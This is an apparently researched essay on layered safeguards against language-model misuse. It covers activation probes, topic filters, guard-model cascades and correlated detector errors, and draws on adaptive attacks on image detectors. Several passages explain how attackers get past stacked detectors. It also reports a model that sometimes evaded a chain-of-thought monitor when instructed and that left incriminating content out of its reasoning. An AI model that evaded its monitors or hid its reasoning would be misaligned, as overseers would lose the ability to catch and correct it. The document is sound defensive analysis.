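Google DeepMind has developed probes for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cover only the prompt and give it a single score. The main difficulty was length, because the harmful prompts used in training were short, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. They therefore tested the probes on harmful requests placed among large amounts of ordinary code.

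A simple probe averages the scores of all the tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the score of a long prompt. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average still rounds to −1.00. A probe that takes only the highest score detects the request, but false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores too high by chance. If these errors are independent, a harmless prompt of 500 tokens almost never triggers an alarm, while one of 900,000 does so about 59% of the time.

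| Detector | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% |

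An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens, with weights learned in training, but it still missed most harmful long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a different design for further tests, which averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average. This filters out isolated spikes, much as Anthropic's smoothing does, without diluting a harmful request in a long prompt. Training on long prompts did about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations were too large to hold in the processors' memory.

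The chosen probe missed 26% of conversations that gradually became harmful, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. The probe also missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten to disguise them, while Gemini missed 21%. That model rewrote each request only once and got no feedback from the detector. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

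They also built a cascade like the one Mayoral-Vilches tested, in which Gemini judges only the prompts where the probe's score is inconclusive. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. These figures are too uncertain for the exact ranking to mean much.

### OpenAI's topic filter

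OpenAI's first stage has an easier task. For GPT-6 Astra, fast classifiers check whether each conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the two areas where OpenAI applies its strictest safeguards. Some of these classifiers read text and others read activations, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the second stage, a language model trained to reason about safety policy. This model decides which category of threat, if any, a response belongs to, and blocks high-risk responses.

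Recognising a subject is easier than recognising an intention. An attacker has to hide what the conversation is about to get past a topic filter, while a first stage trained to spot jailbreaks might miss an unfamiliar one that discusses the subject openly. But legitimate biologists and security engineers routinely discuss these subjects, so a topic filter sends their conversations to the slower model too. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of misuse instead, which should send less legitimate work to the second stage but is a harder task for a detector that uses little compute.

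For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs activation classifiers while the model writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. The text resumes if the check finds nothing wrong, so a false alarm delays the user only briefly.

### Flags that lead to something other than a refusal

Filters can respond to a flag by moving the user to a less capable model instead of refusing, as Anthropic's did for some users when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered this switch, though the same question later received a normal answer. Developers can also put different detectors around one model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's November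 2026 system card, says the two products are the same model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

Other detectors only send conversations for later review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that prompts Claude after each response to judge whether the conversation involved anything harmful. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the check adds only a short instruction and a few words of output. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These rates are measured against the classifier's labels, so a harmful conversation that both systems failed to flag would not count as a miss.

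That false positive rate would be far too high for a system that blocks. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment only marks conversations for investigation, and that Anthropic still relies on real-time safeguards to stop harmful ones. Self-assessment has all the context an exchange classifier has, but the objection to sharing the prompt applies to it even more strongly, because a prompt that has already got Claude to answer may also affect how Claude judges the answer.

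Unlike the detectors above, OpenAI's misalignment monitor reads the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. The monitor checks this reasoning and the model's actions for signs that an AI agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by deleting files nobody asked it to delete. It runs in parallel with the agent and can pause or end the conversation, but OpenAI warns that harm may occur before the monitor does so.

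A monitor like this depends on the model writing down what it is doing. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

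### What developers keep private

Outsiders can reconstruct the general shape of these pipelines but not every detail. The safeguards section of the Astra system card is a public summary of a longer internal report, and OpenAI leaves out details that could help attackers. Anthropic published a redacted version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It removed proprietary information, material that could help attackers and unfinished analyses.

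Google's paper gives more detail on how its probes work, but it describes research versions. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, which may differ from the ones they tested. The published error rates are therefore evidence about the designs, and the rates in the live service could be higher or lower.

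## Complementary errors: when a second detector adds protection

If a pipeline blocks every request that either of two detectors flags, and each detector misses 10% of harmful requests, the pipeline misses 1% only if the detectors' misses are independent. If the attacks that get past one detector usually get past the other too, the second adds much less protection than its own miss rate would lead one to expect.

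### The conditional miss rate

The conditional miss rate is the share of the first detector's misses that the second detector also misses. With m₂|₁ for this rate,

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂|₁

When two detectors err independently, the second detector's miss rate on attacks the first one missed, m₂|₁, equals its overall miss rate, m₂. When their errors are complementary, meaning they tend to miss different attacks, m₂|₁ is lower than m₂. The second detector catches everything the first lets through if m₂|₁ is zero, and adds false positives but no protection if it is 100%.

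The covariance of the two detectors' misses expresses the same thing. Let M₁ be 1 when the first detector misses a harmful request and 0 when it catches it, and define M₂ in the same way for the second. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both miss, so

joint miss rate = E[M₁M₂] = m₁m₂ + Cov(M₁, M₂)

where E is the average over harmful requests. The covariance is positive when misses tend to fall on the same requests and negative when they tend to fall on different ones.

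Suppose two detectors each catch every request in the easier half of the harmful requests and miss 20% of the harder half, so each misses 10% overall. If their errors are independent within the harder half, they miss the same 4% of it, which is 2% of all harmful requests. Independence across all harmful requests would give 1%. The conditional miss rate, the share of the first detector's misses that the second also misses, is 20%. The covariance is 0.01 and the correlation coefficient is only about 0.11, but this doubles the joint miss rate. With a third detector of the same kind, the joint rate would be 0.4%, four times what independence predicts.

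A detector that misses fewer harmful requests overall can therefore add less protection as a second stage. Suppose the first detector misses 10% of harmful requests. If the second misses 30% of harmful requests, including 30% of those the first missed, 3% get past both. If the second misses only 10% overall but 60% of those the first missed, 6% get past both.

If a pipeline blocks any request that either detector flags, its false positive rate is the sum of the detectors' individual rates, a₁ + a₂, minus the share of harmless requests that both flag. A second detector therefore blocks fewer additional harmless requests when its false alarms overlap with the first detector's.

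### Programs that fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem decades earlier with N-version programming, an idea from 1978 in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. The case for it assumed that separately written programs fail independently. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap.

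Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran each program on a million random tests and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while the paper's statistics imply that there would have been about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently.

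Individual pairs could be much worse than that. One program failed on 97 tests, and a program from the other university failed on 94 of those (about 97%), even though it failed on only 0.23% of all tests. Many other pairs never failed together.

The students had made mistakes on the same parts of the problem. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. But a shared fault didn't always lead to shared failures. Although four students made the same mistake in comparing angles, it caused more than one program to fail on the same test only eight times.

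Knight and Leveson caution that they studied one small application and that other programs might behave differently. They conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of inaccurate statements about their work.

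### Why independent work produces dependent errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained how programs could fail together even if their authors never communicated. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose programs would fail on input x. For any particular input, two programs picked at random fail independently, each with probability θ(x). Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

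E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs. Unless every input is equally difficult, this variance is positive, so the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In the detector example above, θ is 0.2 on the harder half and 0 on the easier half, so its variance is 0.01, the same as the covariance.

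For k detectors under a blocking rule, the joint miss rate in this model is E[θᵏ]. If 1% of attacks fool every detector that developers know how to build, adding more stages cannot bring the joint miss rate below 1%.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to programs written by different methods, and shows that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint failure rate is E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). The covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. In these models, the average joint failure rate of two detectors built the same way is at best what it would be if they failed independently, but it can be lower than that if they are built differently.

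### The CASCADE study

CASCADE (Luo and Han, 2026) provides the most detailed figures on combinations of language-model defences, covering 19 attacks and 15 defences. Every attack uses single prompts from a user who sees only the model's answers, although some of the prompts came from earlier work with access to other models' internals.

They narrowed down the attacks and defences in four steps. First they tried the attacks on six undefended models, giving similar attacks the same number of attempts, and kept five that worked well and represented different types. Next they measured how much each defence, alone or combined with others at the same stage, harmed ordinary answers, and dropped the most damaging. They then tested the remaining defences against the five attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Finally, they combined the preferred defences across three stages: guards on the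 prompt, changes to the prompt such as an added safety reminder, and guards that read the response together with the prompt.

No single defence was best at everything. Luo and Han report how much each one reduced the attack success rate, averaged over the five attacks and two models. They don't compare combinations with what we would expect if the guards failed independently, but multiplying the shares of attack success that each guard left gives a rough estimate. For example, two response guards that remove 67.0% and 70.8% of attack success should together leave 0.330 × 0.292, or 9.6%, of it.

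| Combination | Predicted reduction | Observed reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Response guards: Llama Guard 3 (67.0%) and WildGuard (70.8%) | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| The same two plus GuardReasoner (67.2%) | 96.8% | 86.7% |
| Prompt guards: perplexity filter (19.2%) and Prompt Guard 2 (54.0%) | 62.8% | 69.6% |

The three response guards together left 13.3% of attack success, about four times the 3.2% predicted by multiplying their averages. These predictions are only illustrative because the averages cover very different attacks. Multiplying the rates for each attack and then averaging the results predicts that 16.4% of attack success would remain with the pair and 12.6% with all three, close to what Luo and Han observed. Almost all of the shortfall in protection therefore comes from some attacks being hard for every guard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. One attack still succeeded 97% of the time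 on both models with Llama Guard 3, 90% and 93% with GuardReasoner, and 65% and 60% with WildGuard. With all three guards together, it succeeded 53% and 51% of the time.

Together, the two prompt guards in the last row did better than predicted. Neither is impressive alone, but their errors are complementary. The perplexity filter, which rejects improbable text, nearly eliminated an attack that still succeeded on 60% to 71% of goals against Prompt Guard 2. Prompt Guard 2 completely stopped two attacks that the filter didn't affect.

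These success rates count an attack as successful if any of up to 80 attempts at a goal succeeds, so they are not miss rates on single inputs. The results for one attack on GPT-3.5 are closer to single-input rates. Of 500 tries, 412 succeeded without a guard, 10 with Llama Guard 3, 16 with WildGuard and 9 with both. If both guards judged the same answers, WildGuard missed about 4% of the tries that succeeded without a guard, but nine of the ten that Llama Guard 3 missed. Ten cases are very few, and some may be errors by the model that judged whether answers were harmful. In tests with defences in place, this judge agreed with the researchers' own labels 90% of the time. When it wrongly labels a harmless answer as harmful, every guard that correctly let the answer through appears to have missed an attack.

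Adding guards on the prompt helped more than adding a third guard on the response. With Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard checking responses, attacks succeeded 16.3% of the time. Adding GuardReasoner as a third response guard reduced that to 13.3%, while adding two prompt guards instead reduced it to 5.4%. This comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets two extra guards against one, and one of the two is a much larger model. The two stages were weak against different attacks. The attack that most often got past the two response guards succeeded about 55% of the time against them, but only about 20% of the time against the prompt guards. Another succeeded about half the time against the prompt guards but only about 10% of the time against the response guards.

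Small differences between these figures mean little. The prompt guards alone stopped one attack completely, but it succeeded on 3% of goals when Luo and Han added the response guards. Under a blocking rule, an extra guard can't let more attacks through, so the difference probably comes from variation between runs or from the judge.

Luo and Han recommend three combinations.

| Priority | Defences | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
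|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two prompt guards, a safety reminder, three response guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Answer quality | Two prompt guards, two response guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Low memory | Two prompt guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

They then tested these combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a different and larger set of harmful goals. The strongest combination reduced attack success by 100% and 96.3%, respectively. It also rejected 7.6% and 8.0% of 250 harmless but borderline-looking prompts, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card. The low-memory pair rejected only 1.2% of these prompts, but one attack still succeeded against it 57% of the time on Gemini. False positive rates on such prompts are much higher than on ordinary traffic, but the extra protection did come with more rejections of harmless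 prompts.

The study's main limitation is that Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success on undefended models. They acknowledge that this may have excluded attacks that work against particular defences. The overlap they measured between the guards' misses therefore applies to this set of attacks, and an attacker who knows the pipeline would look for others.

Luo and Han's selection procedure picks good configurations at each stage before combining them, so it can discard two mediocre ones that would have caught each other's misses. They mention this possibility, but testing every combination would have taken far more computation.

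### Anthropic's probe and classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues looked for complementary errors among Anthropic's own detectors. They compared the activation probe with the two separate classifiers from their first cascade, a version of Claude Haiku and a smaller model. The test set had about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of those testers had contributed to the classifiers' training data.

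The measure was Spearman rank correlation, which is high when two detectors rank the exchanges similarly from least to most suspicious. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores also gave the lowest attack success rate of any pair, well below that of either detector alone. Combining the two separate classifiers brought only a modest improvement, although the smaller one uses far more compute than the probe.

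Complementary errors also explain how a cascade can outperform its second stage. Cunningham and colleagues sent the Haiku classifier only the exchanges that the probe flagged as suspicious, then averaged the two scores. This system let through fewer attacks than the Haiku classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute on that test set.

Cunningham and colleagues tuned each pair's weights on the test set, but this probably doesn't explain the advantage of combining the probe with the Haiku classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well for that pair. Rank correlation is an indirect measure of shared misses because it covers the whole range of scores, while the protection from a blocking rule depends on whether the same attacks fall below both thresholds. Two detectors could rank most attacks differently and still miss the same few. The pair's lower attack success rate is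 stronger evidence that their misses differed, at least on these stored attacks.

### What makes errors differ

In the CASCADE study, Luo and Han used WildGuard both on prompts and on whole exchanges, which gives a fairly clean test of how much the input matters. The guard had different weaknesses depending on what it read. The attack that most often beat the response guards succeeded 23% and 26% of the time on the two models when WildGuard read prompts, but 65% and 60% of the time when it read exchanges. Another attack showed the opposite pattern, succeeding 60% and 72% of the time when WildGuard read prompts and 38% and 35% of the time when it read exchanges.

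The base model probably matters too, but its effect is harder to isolate. Anthropic's probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, while the separate classifiers read text and were built on smaller models. The probe's errors could differ because of the larger model, the activations or both. Training data doesn't easily explain the difference, because Cunningham and colleagues trained all three detectors on similar data. They even took the probe's training labels from another text classifier, which might have taught the probe that classifier's mistakes. Labels from their usual source gave similar results.

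Training two detectors on different data may not be enough to make their errors differ. Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fooled others trained on different pictures. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. Two guard models from different companies could therefore still miss the same attacks, especially if neither company had examples of them.

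Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways several components could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the designs differ. A pipeline developer can do something similar by collecting the attacks that the first detector misses and choosing the second detector by its performance on them. Viola and Jones trained the later stages of their face detector in much the same way.

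A good first detector leaves few misses to study. If Anthropic's probe let through 1.4% of 7,000 attack exchanges, only about 100 would be available for estimating how often another detector also misses those attacks. The problem gets worse as detectors improve. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at extremely low failure rates no feasible experiment can establish that programs fail independently. If two detectors each miss one attack in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both would be expected to miss the same attack once in a million. Checking that would take millions of attacks, varied enough to represent the ones the pipeline will face.

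### Disagreement as a signal

When detectors make different errors, disagreement between them can be a warning. Suppose a pipeline blocks requests that score 90% or higher, and one detector scores a request at 60% while another scores it at 2%. Neither score is high enough to block the request, but the gap between them may be a reason to examine it further.

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, tested this idea on classifiers that identify attacks in network traffic. They trained six different types of classifier and measured disagreement by the variance of their predicted probabilities. They combined this with measures of the group's uncertainty and of how unusual the traffic looked. They compared the signals by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Each signal alone scored between 0.138 and 0.549. A two-step method that first predicted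 the type of tampering, then weighted the signals to suit it, averaged 0.942. They report inconsistent results for a single set of weights, giving 0.971 in one place and an average of 0.579 in another.

Disagreement among the classifiers was much more useful against some attacks than others. For four attacks that exploit how a classifier responds to small changes, the best weights gave disagreement 43% to 53% of the total. For another attack, which shifts the overall statistics of the traffic, disagreement got only 1.3%, and detection relied mostly on the measure of unusual traffic. An ordinary vote among the six classifiers was right only 49% of the time on that traffic, so the classifiers were often wrong without disagreeing in a useful way.

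Olukola and Rahimi also tried two attacks designed with full knowledge of the system. Against the stronger one, AMDS classified 94.4% of the traffic correctly, but an ordinary vote among similar classifiers reached 95.8%. Neither attack lowered the suspicion score, so this was a weak test of what a capable attacker could do. If an attacker finds an input that every detector confidently scores as harmless, it gets past a blocking rule, and there is no disagreement among the detectors to reveal it.

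## Why knowing the pipeline changes the odds

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether combining weak detectors gives strong protection. The tests used image classifiers and an attacker who knew every part of the defence, and the attacker got through each time. Multiplying the detectors' miss rates would have predicted much better protection. For example, if three detectors each miss 10% of harmful requests and a pipeline blocks whatever any of them flags, multiplying gives a combined miss rate of 0.1%, and a fourth detector of the same quality would lower it to 0.01%.

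The reasoning depends on three premises:

1. The detectors err independently, at their measured rates, on the inputs the attacker sends.
2. The attacker picks those inputs blindly.
3. No single change to an input defeats several detectors.

### How each premise fails

Detectors often miss the same inputs even in ordinary attacks, as the guard models in the CASCADE study did. But even if detectors' errors were independent when the developer measured them, the measured miss rates can fail to hold against an attacker. A miss rate is an average over a particular set of inputs, and attackers don't have to draw from that set. If two detectors each miss 10% of a test set independently, 1% of it gets past both. An attacker who can recognise that 1% will send nothing else. Each detector's miss rate is then 100%, and multiplying the two rates gives 100% instead of 1%.

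As for the second premise, suppose someone can word a request in a billion ways, and three independent detectors each miss 1% of the wordings. One wording in a million passes all three, so about 1,000 wordings work. An attacker choosing at random would need about a million attempts to find one. An attacker with copies of the detectors can make those attempts in private, and can use the detectors' scores to guide the search and need far fewer. Even a refusal without a score can help the attacker, as McKenzie and colleagues showed on their own pipeline.

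Adding detectors would eventually stop the attacker in that example. A fourth would leave about ten working wordings, and a fifth would probably leave none. The third premise matters if one way of rewriting requests makes every detector miss 90% of them instead of 1%. Three detectors would then stop only 27% of the rewritten requests, and five would stop 41%. A universal jailbreak has a similar effect on a language model's safeguards.

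Against an attacker who knows the pipeline, the developer has to ask whether any input passes every stage and still does harm, and how hard it would be to find. For detectors f₁ to f_k with thresholds t₁ to t_k, the attacker needs a member of the set

S = {x : f₁(x) < t₁, …, f_k(x) < t_k, and x does harm}

where fᵢ(x) is the score that stage i gives when the attacker sends x. Under a blocking rule, adding a detector can take inputs out of S and can't put any in. A test with static attacks estimates what share of a fixed collection falls in S. That share can be tiny while S still has many members, some of them easy to find.

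### Tests on image detectors

An attack on an image classifier "does harm" when it makes the classifier get a picture wrong even though the picture has hardly changed. Researchers can therefore measure how hard an attack is by its distortion, the size of the smallest change they can find that works. The figures below measure distortion as straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

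In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the developer trained it but has no copy, and a perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector itself. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack than some of the detectors' designers had, and even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

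One of the ten was a network retrained to put altered pictures in a separate category. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the pictures altered by an attacker who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the attack at the retrained network, they succeeded every time, and the average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Keeping a detector's parameters secret didn't protect it either, since attacks developed on a substitute trained the same way on different data also worked on the original.

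These were single detectors. He and colleagues studied two combinations whose designers intended the parts to make up for each other's weaknesses.

The first, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original picture, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, then flags the picture if the three predictions differ too much. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy at telling ordinary pictures from ones altered by static attacks. The second combination has one general classifier and a group of specialists, each trained on some of the categories, and treats disagreement among them as a sign of tampering. For the third, He and colleagues used a blocking rule to combine three detectors that had not been designed to work together.

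They started with 100 random test images from each dataset and kept those the classifier labelled correctly. With full knowledge of the defences, they fooled feature squeezing and the specialists on every one of these images, and they also got past the three combined detectors.

| Defence | Pictures | Average distortion without it | Average distortion with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer colours only | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 |
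| Smoothing only | Digits | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Feature squeezing (both) | Digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Fewer colours only | Small photographs | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing only | Small photographs | 0.214 | 0.205 |
| Feature squeezing (both) | Small photographs | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| General classifier and specialists | Digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three unrelated detectors | Small photographs | 0.11 | 0.18 |

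The combinations did make the attacker's job harder, but by much less than multiplying the detectors' miss rates would have predicted. Feature squeezing on digits required 23% more distortion than its stronger part alone, and the three unrelated detectors required about 60% more than no detector. He and colleagues considered these distortions small, and nobody would notice the one needed to get past the three detectors.

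On photographs, feature squeezing took less distortion to beat (0.601) than colour reduction alone (0.945). This looks wrong, because a picture that fools the combination should nearly always fool colour reduction too. The search against colour reduction probably stopped before finding the smallest change that would have worked. Figures like these are upper limits on the distortion an attacker needs, and a better search could lower them.

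He et al. also checked whether a picture made to fool one of the three unrelated detectors fooled the others. The first detector uses the picture itself, the second uses the classifier's inner layers, and the third applies a statistical test to the classifier's last hidden layer.

| Pictures made to fool | Also fooled the picture reader | Also fooled the inner-layer reader | Also fooled the statistical test |
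|---|---|---|---|
| The picture reader | – | 43% | 96% |
| The inner-layer reader | 51% | – | 92% |
| The statistical test | 21% | 18% | – |

The statistical test added almost no protection against an attacker who could already fool either of the other two detectors. But each of those two caught about four in five of the pictures made to fool the statistical test, so an attacker who knew only about that test would often have failed. An attacker who knew about all three could search for a picture that fooled them all at once, though this required the extra distortion shown in the last row of the earlier table.

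By 2020, designers had mostly learned to run adaptive tests on their own defences, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen image defences they studied.

### Could enough different defences be strong?

In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) accept that attackers can easily get round a small set of weak defences, so they use many and make them as different as possible. Each weak defence is a classifier trained on pictures altered by one transformation, such as rotation, shifting, compression or noise removal. Athena applies all the transformations to an incoming picture and combines the classifiers' answers by a vote or an average. The attacker's changes may survive some of the transformations, but they are less likely to survive most of them. Meng and colleagues built 72 such classifiers for handwritten digits and 22 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

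Athena tries to label altered pictures correctly rather than reject them, so it isn't strictly a pipeline of detectors. But the argument for it is the same, because an attacker facing the majority vote has to fool at least half of the classifiers with one picture.

Diversity helped against attackers who didn't know about the defence. Ensembles that mixed kinds of transformation usually made fewer errors than ensembles using only rotations or only shifts, and on CIFAR-100 their error rate was at least 20% lower than the next best. Diversity also helped against attackers with limited access, who could see only the final label and make up to 5,000 queries. They had to alter pictures much more than they did to fool an unprotected classifier.

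Meng and colleagues also ran adaptive tests. In one, the attacker knew all 22 CIFAR-100 classifiers and the voting rule, and added up changes aimed at one classifier after another until enough of them failed or the total change exceeded a set limit. When the limit was 5% of the size of the original picture (by the same straight-line measure), the attack fooled the vote on 7.4% of 500 pictures, and each altered picture fooled an average of one classifier. When the limit was 27.5%, the attack succeeded on 71.8% of the pictures, and each fooled an average of 18 classifiers.

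Meng and colleagues stress how slow this was. At the higher limit, a picture took 34 seconds to make, 170 times as long as one made without regard to Athena. On digits with all 72 classifiers, it took about ten minutes. A service that gets thousands of attacks a day might benefit from that delay, but an attacker who needs one good picture can easily wait ten minutes.

The tests were adaptive but not very strong. The first attack was built from a quick method that takes a single step in the most promising direction. He and colleagues had warned three years earlier that this method can fail where slower, repeated searches succeed. The second test used a proper search, and the attack worked better as the attacker learned about more of the classifiers, without needing larger changes to the pictures. However, the attacker considered only a few kinds of transformation.

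The heavily altered pictures also looked odd, so Meng and colleagues put a detector in front of Athena. On digits, it caught 89.8% of the pictures from the first adaptive test, and the two together handled more than 90% correctly at every level of distortion. However, the attacker had tried to fool only the vote, so the result for the detector and vote together is static, even though the test of the vote was adaptive. The detector was adapted from the statistical test in He and colleagues' trio. Over 90% of the pictures made to fool the other two detectors in that trio had also fooled the statistical test by accident.

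Athena does show that variety raises the distortion and computing time an attacker needs. Distortion limits someone altering a photograph that people will look at, but it matters much less to someone writing a prompt, who can rewrite the whole text as long as the model can still parse it.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that noticing a tampered picture is, in one sense, hardly easier than classifying it correctly. Researchers had turned to detectors partly because noticing the tampering seemed easier.

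His theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system that gives each picture either a label or a rejection. The system is robust on a picture x up to distance ε if it labels x itself correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects it. From any such system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2. Given a possibly altered picture x̂, the new classifier works as follows:

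1. If the original system gives x̂ a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system doesn't reject, and use that picture's label.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search in step 2 will always find a picture, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. If the search finds a different picture x′, then x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. The system never gives a wrong label within ε of x, so the label of x′ must be right.

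The argument comes from error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε. The option to reject inputs therefore roughly doubles the distance up to which a defender can be robust.

The proof doesn't depend on how the system decides what to reject. A classifier combined with five detectors still either labels or rejects each picture, so the theorem applies to the whole pipeline as long as it judges each picture separately. Stacking detectors therefore doesn't remove the need to solve robust classification.

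Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published detectors. One paper claimed 75% accuracy on small photographs under attacks of size 2.9, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defence. That would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks of size 1.45, when the best one then known reached 30%. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier far better than anyone had built, but none of the papers mentioned one. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Tramèr concludes that the claims deserve suspicion, and notes that other researchers later broke many of these detectors.

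Certified defences allow a check in the other direction because their robustness is mathematically guaranteed and so can't have been overstated. The best certified classifier in the comparison was robust on 39% of photographs at a given distance. The theorem therefore predicts a detector robust on 39% at twice that distance, and an actual certified detector reached 37%.

The theorem doesn't rule out efficient detectors for problems that have no efficient robust classifier, because step 2 would require searching more pictures than any real system could. Tramèr doubts that this explains the published claims, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of training data than by a lack of computing power.

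The theorem also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two inputs is never more than the total distance of going through a third. The usual measure of an adversarial patch's size (a patch is a visible sticker that confuses a classifier) doesn't satisfy this. Prompts fit the theorem even less well, because a jailbreak may share almost no words with the plain request, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between them.

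The theorem also uses a worst-case definition of robustness, so one bad picture within ε counts as a failure even if no attacker could find it in a lifetime. A pipeline that fails this standard could still be worth having if its remaining holes are hard enough to find, or of little use to whoever finds them.

### When the stages' demands conflict

The possibility that S is empty is the best argument for layers. In the image tests, fooling the detectors together took more distortion because they required somewhat different changes to the input. If those requirements conflict strongly enough, every input that passes all the stages may be useless to the attacker, and S is then empty even though each detector misses many attacks.

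Language models make this more plausible, because the attacker usually wants a long, accurate answer. If a response check recognises dangerous instructions, the attacker has to get the model to disguise them, and the model has to write the disguise while also getting the chemistry right. The two disguising attacks described earlier cut Claude Opus 4's GPQA Diamond score from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%, leaving about half and about 15% of its advantage over guessing, respectively.

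Such losses compound over a long project. If someone needed ten correct answers in a row, and the model answered each one independently at its GPQA accuracy, the chance of success would be about 5% without an attack, 0.08% under the milder attack and roughly 1 in 80,000 under the harsher one. The true penalty could be much smaller, because real projects don't consist of multiple-choice questions and people can check some answers as they go.

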